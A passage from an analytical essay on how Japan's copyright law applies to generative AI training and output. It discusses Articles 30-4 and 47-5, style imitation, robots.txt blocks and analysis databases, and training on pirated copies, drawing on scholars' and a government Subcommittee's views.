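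Ueno explains the idea with two older examples. A plagiarism checker may show the passages that match a submitted essay, and a medical system may show parts of the case reports behind its recommended treatment. Users want to know whether the essay is copied or which treatment to choose, and the excerpts support the answer. A news service that answered a question and quoted a line as evidence could make a similar argument. This would be hard if its answers closely followed most of an article, because readers might then have little reason to open the original. Ueno expects the scope of Article 47-5 to become a major issue in Japan.

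Japanese newspapers began suing the AI search company Perplexity in August 2025. Under the Subcommittee's approach, a court hearing a case about an AI search service would need to consider what the company intended its answers to include, how much of the articles those answers reproduced, and whether the reproduction was incidental to the result.

Article 47-5 is unlikely to help the company with the thirty pictures. The Subcommittee explains that if a new image contains original expression from an old one, the borrowed expression is part of the result and cannot be incidental to it. The company would generally need the illustrator's permission.

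### Infringement in the output

Even if the training was lawful, the output can infringe copyright. The owner has to show both similarity and dependence. For similarity, people must be able to directly perceive the work's essential expressive features in the output. Dependence is clear if the user knew the work and used the model to reproduce its expression, for instance by uploading the picture or typing its title. If the user did not know the work but it was in the training data, the Subcommittee expects courts normally to presume dependence. If it was not in the training data either, the resemblance is a coincidence and does not infringe. A user who infringes without intent or negligence may face an injunction and may have to pay something like a licence fee, but is not liable for damages or criminal penalties. Users can rebut the presumption of dependence by showing that technical safeguards,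 such as an output filter, ensure that the model does not output original expression from its training data. It is unclear how often this defence will succeed, since owners will usually sue because the model has produced something similar. One opinion in the Subcommittee was that safeguards could only show that the user was not negligent, and Ueno writes that the circumstances in which they would disprove dependence need further study.

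## When training unreasonably harms the copyright owner

A developer with no enjoyment purpose can still lose the exception under the proviso if copying a work would unreasonably prejudice its owner's interests. The Subcommittee explains the proviso as a safeguard, needed because the main clause is broad, works sell in many markets, and new technology may bring unforeseen uses. A court would ask whether the use conflicts with the market for the owner's work or obstructs a potential future market for it, taking into account changes in technology and in how people use works.

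This test does not define the market for a work. An illustrator might say the market includes commissions for new pictures in her style, and a newspaper might say it includes licences for AI training. The Subcommittee's members argued at length over both.

### A flood of work in one creator's style

Ueno describes the illustrator's problem using the example of a developer who trains a model extensively on Studio Ghibli's films or Akira Toriyama's manga. The model then produces large amounts of new material in the same style. The creator may lose customers even if the developer wanted only the style, and so had no enjoyment purpose, and even if the output contains no original expression from the works.

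The Subcommittee's main answer is that the proviso does not apply. It accepts that such output could replace demand for a particular creator or work, but says the proviso does not cover this kind of prejudice because copyright does not protect style. It also points out that the proviso concerns the particular work the developer copied. This may be its best argument against the illustrator, because the commission she loses is for a picture that does not exist yet.

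The next sentence of the General Understanding reports "a certain number" of opinions that the proviso could apply if AI output replaced demand for a creator or her works. Google had wanted this minority view deleted. Ueno says that members debated the wording intensely, and that this is the only minority view kept in the main text of the final version instead of a footnote.

The cautious side argues that an owner's "interests" need not be the same as the damage she suffers from infringement. This reading is reasonable, because the proviso would add little to the ordinary rules on output if only infringing output could prejudice an owner. Ueno cites the scholars Yasuyuki Echi and Toshiya Kaneko for the cautious position. By his summary, they argue that training specialised in one creator's works could impair future sales of those works.

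The copyright scholar Yoshiyuki Tamura (2025) examines both scholars in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* ("Copyright Law Issues Surrounding Generative AI"), and on his account neither goes quite that far. Echi would apply the proviso only to styles so close to expression that protecting them would do little to restrict other creators. He gives no examples, and Tamura suspects that these cases may involve shared expression anyway. (Specialists do disagree about where style ends. In 2009 the Osaka District Court found no infringement in a dispute over illustrations in a book about condominiums. Tamura thinks this kind of resemblance is exactly what the law should leave free, but he reports that scholars are split on the case.)

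Kaneko would instead apply the proviso if a model is fairly likely to output expression similar to the works it was trained on and the developer has no suitable safeguard against this. Tamura would narrow the test to developers who could have added an effective safeguard at reasonable cost but did not. Neither version would help an illustrator if the model reproduces only their style.

Ueno gives three reasons for doubting the cautious view. The first is that a creator who loses business to stylistic imitation has not lost anything that copyright protects, so it is hard to call the loss unreasonable prejudice to a copyright owner. This partly assumes what the cautious side disputes. The undisputed database example also shows that the proviso can cover more than the loss of an audience, since a company that sells a database for analysis loses a fee from a developer who was never going to enjoy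 the contents. But the example helps the illustrator only a little, because the database company loses a sale of the work that the developer copied, while she loses a sale of something else.

Ueno's comparison with reverse engineering is stronger. Everyone agrees that Article 30-4 lets an engineer copy a program to study it. If she then writes a rival program that uses the same algorithms but none of the original code, the first company may lose sales, and Ueno asks whether the proviso would then make her original copying unlawful. That would be odd, because copyright does not protect algorithms. The cautious side could answer that the engineer still has to write her program, whereas a model can produce thousands of pictures with hardly any work. That difference makes the harm larger, but it does not explain why this kind of harm should count under the proviso.

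Tamura takes the point about scale seriously, acknowledging that imitating the manga artist Eiichiro Oda used to require considerable skill, which limited the damage, and that now anyone can do it. But he replies that if many more people can make good work easily, there is less reason to encourage creators with wider rights, and that rights are politically hard to cut back once extended. He also expects almost all creators to use AI soon. His argument relies partly on a forecast, and it offers little to an illustrator who loses her income in the meantime.

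Ueno's remaining concern is that a broad proviso would discourage people from developing specialised models. This objection is weak on its own, since the cautious members presumably wanted to discourage some of those models. It is stronger as a point about uncertainty, because a developer would have to predict, when it copied the works, whether its customers would later stop buying from a particular artist.

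Even on the main view, the illustrator may have a claim outside copyright. The Subcommittee notes that someone who generates large amounts of imitative work could be liable in tort if they intentionally or negligently harm another person's business or personal interests. She would also have to prove the other elements of the claim, including causation.

### Whether the proviso reaches beyond analysis databases

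Ueno also argues that the old limit from Article 47-7 still applies to the acts that article already allowed, so essentially only an analysis database can trigger the proviso. This would settle the style question for most training.

Ueno relies on the history of the 2018 amendment. Lawmakers put Article 30-4 in Layer 1, which covers uses that normally do not harm owners, so unreasonable harm should be exceptional. They also meant to widen the exception for analysis. Ueno cites an upper-house committee's resolution to keep existing uses exempt, and reasons that copying that was lawful before the amendment should not have become unlawful. He accepts that the proviso on unreasonable harm might apply more broadly to acts that the amendment newly permitted.

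A company that stores works on its own disks to train a model is doing what the 2009 exception allowed, so on Ueno's reading it would generally need to worry only about analysis databases. If it also gave the dataset to another firm, it could not rely on the old law in the same way.

Echi and Tamura both disagree with Ueno. Tamura points out that the current proviso is worded generally, that the Diet dropped the old wording about databases, and that circumstances have changed since 2018 with the rise of generative AI. The resolutions, including one adopted by the lower house, are not legally binding. Tamura also doubts that statements in parliament reveal a single intention that courts should follow, because there are many legislators and a later choice not to amend a law also counts as a decision.

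The text of Article 30-4 favours Echi and Tamura. Ueno could answer that the Diet needed general words because the article also covers many uses unrelated to analysis, but the Diet could have kept the narrower rule for analysis alongside those words. His argument is better as evidence of what lawmakers expected in 2018 than as a limit on what they enacted.

The Subcommittee refused to decide. Footnote 26 of the General Understanding records an opinion that matches Ueno's. Footnote 27 says that its examples about analysis databases do not necessarily rule out other triggers for the proviso, and that this depends on the facts of each case. It then discusses only how the undisputed database example would apply to material on the web.

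Tamura proposes a different limit. He thinks the exception exists so that copyright does not stop people from processing the large amount of material available online. In his view, the proviso should therefore protect an owner only when developers can respect her wishes without giving up large-scale collection. Developers can program a crawler to follow a standard technical signal or skip password-protected pages, but they cannot realistically check whether a licence is for sale for each work they collect.

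### A news site that blocks crawlers and sells a data feed

Suppose a newspaper puts its articles on an open website and also sells access to an API through which AI companies can download them in a form ready for analysis. It names the main AI crawlers in robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should not visit. A developer ignores the file, copies ten years of articles from the website and trains a model on them without paying for the API.

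If the newspaper had only posted a notice forbidding AI training, the developer could probably still have relied on Article 30-4. The Subcommittee reasons that exceptions exist to allow use without the owner's permission, and a refusal does not make training more likely to reduce the owner's paying audience.

If the paid feed is an analysis database, a developer who avoids paying for it by collecting the same material from the website may fall under the proviso. Blocking AI crawlers also helps the newspaper, because the Subcommittee says that leaving a site open to them would suggest that no such database was on sale. One opinion, however, was that an open site would only help to show that the developer had not been negligent.

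The block may matter even if the newspaper has not launched the feed yet. If the newspaper has made or licensed analysis databases before, a court could infer from this record and the block that it intends to sell another one. A developer who gets round the block and collects the articles in bulk would then be obstructing a future market. The Subcommittee mentions the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* as publishers that both block AI crawlers and offer licences for analysis. It adds that blocking several of the main AI crawlers can support the inference, since robots.txt currently offers no way to block all AI crawlers without also blocking other crawlers.

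Nakayama and the other scholars objected to this reasoning in their comments, as did some members. A footnote records their opinion that getting round a block does not necessarily obstruct a future market, and that the proviso should not apply even if it does. Ueno concedes that the passage has become quite difficult to understand after repeated revisions.

He also explains why the newspaper's claim may fail. Its feed has to be a database work, meaning that the selection or arrangement of the information is creative, and it has to be in a form that people can readily use for large-scale analysis. Ueno does not think that licensing an ordinary article database for analysis is enough. The developer must also have copied what is creative about the database, which for a news archive might be the editors' choice of which events to cover. Ten years of complete coverage might reproduce that choice,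 but a few hundred scattered articles probably would not. The newspaper would also have to prove dependence on the database, which could be difficult if the crawler visited only the public site.

If the newspaper succeeds, the developer has infringed the copyright in the database but not in the articles. In the final text, the proviso applies "in relation to the relevant database work". According to Ueno, the draft before the last meeting, on 29 February 2024, lacked these words, and the Subcommittee added them after he had commented on the point repeatedly. He cites statements that he and an agency official, Yukihiro Miwa, made at the January meeting giving the same interpretation, so the addition seems to have clarified the passage more than it changed its meaning. A footnote explains that obstructing the market for a database does not obstruct the market for each work in it.

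The limit matters most to people who own the copyright in articles but not in the database. A freelance journalist who kept the copyright in her reports could not rely on the newspaper's feed to stop a developer from training on them. The newspaper could sue, and Ueno thinks it could ask a court to stop the crawling early if the collection was likely enough to end up reproducing the database.

Tamura considers robots.txt a standard that crawlers are already expected to respect, so ignoring it is enough to trigger the proviso, and the newspaper should not need a sales record. But he would not apply the proviso to a site that sells a feed and leaves its public articles open to crawlers, whereas the Subcommittee thinks it might apply there. His reasoning is not confined to databases, so it would also seem to protect the journalist's articles from being copied from the blocked site. A developer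 could still copy the same articles from another site that carried them without a block.

This would give owners something close to an opt-out, which Ueno says Japan does not have. Tamura reports that Maeda and Okumura also oppose it, and that Okumura worries about models learning from a skewed selection of material. Tamura replies that most of the web will probably remain unprotected, and that web data is already a limited sample. He acknowledges that most owners want search engines to find their work, and that robots.txt is not much use to those who also want to stay out of training data.

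### The July 2024 checklist

The agency gave owners more encouraging advice in its July 2024 checklist. It said an owner who publishes work online can legally prevent unlicensed training by also offering the work for sale as part of a training dataset. It recommended blocking crawlers as well, because this helps show that a sale is planned.

Ueno objects that this could mislead people, because under the General Understanding an owner who follows the advice still cannot use the copyright in her own works to forbid the training. He seems to be right. Suppose an illustrator adds twenty pictures to a dataset that a company sells, and a developer copies the same twenty pictures from her website. The developer has copied her pictures but probably not the company's selection of thousands of pictures, and if anyone could sue over that selection, it would be the company. The agency is right that copying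 the dataset itself without permission normally infringes, but it doesn't follow that selling the dataset protects every picture in it wherever a developer finds it.

### Training on pirated copies

Publishers had asked the agency to stop developers from knowingly training on pirated copies. The Subcommittee did not make piracy an automatic bar to the exception. It reasoned that often only the copyright owner can tell whether a copy is unlawful, and that infringing copies range from whole manga on pirate sites to social media posts that quote slightly more than the law allows. Expecting developers to check everything they collect would often be unrealistic.

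The Subcommittee was much less tolerant of developers who know what they are copying. It said they should strictly refrain from collecting data from a site they know hosts pirated works, partly because their visits may bring its operators advertising income. Japanese courts can hold a company responsible for an infringement that someone else physically commits, and the Subcommittee said that knowingly using a pirate site makes this more likely if the model later produces infringing output. So if a user generates a recognisable manga panel, the publisher may be better placed to sue the developer as well as the user. The risk of liability increases further if the developer used a small set of pirated works for additional training, could foresee infringing output and failed to take steps that would have prevented it.

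According to a footnote, some in the Subcommittee went further and thought that the proviso itself is more likely to apply if the developer knew or should have known that the copies were pirated. On that view, the training could infringe even if the model never reproduced anything.

Tamura rejects this because of how the Act is drafted. Article 47-5 allows people to show excerpts, but expressly excludes anyone who knows that the source is an infringing copy. Article 30-4 has no such exclusion, and neither does the part of Article 47-5 that allows preparatory copying. He infers that lawmakers left it out so that developers could collect material in bulk without checking where each copy came from. He also doubts that developers should normally be responsible for what users generate, unless the developers specialised the model to reproduce particular works.

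The drafting supports him, but his own test for the proviso supports the opposite conclusion in at least one situation. The Subcommittee suggests that owners tell developers about known pirate sites so that developers can exclude them. If both sides agreed on a standard list, a crawler could skip those sites about as easily as it follows robots.txt, and it would be hard to argue that large-scale training requires collecting from them anyway.
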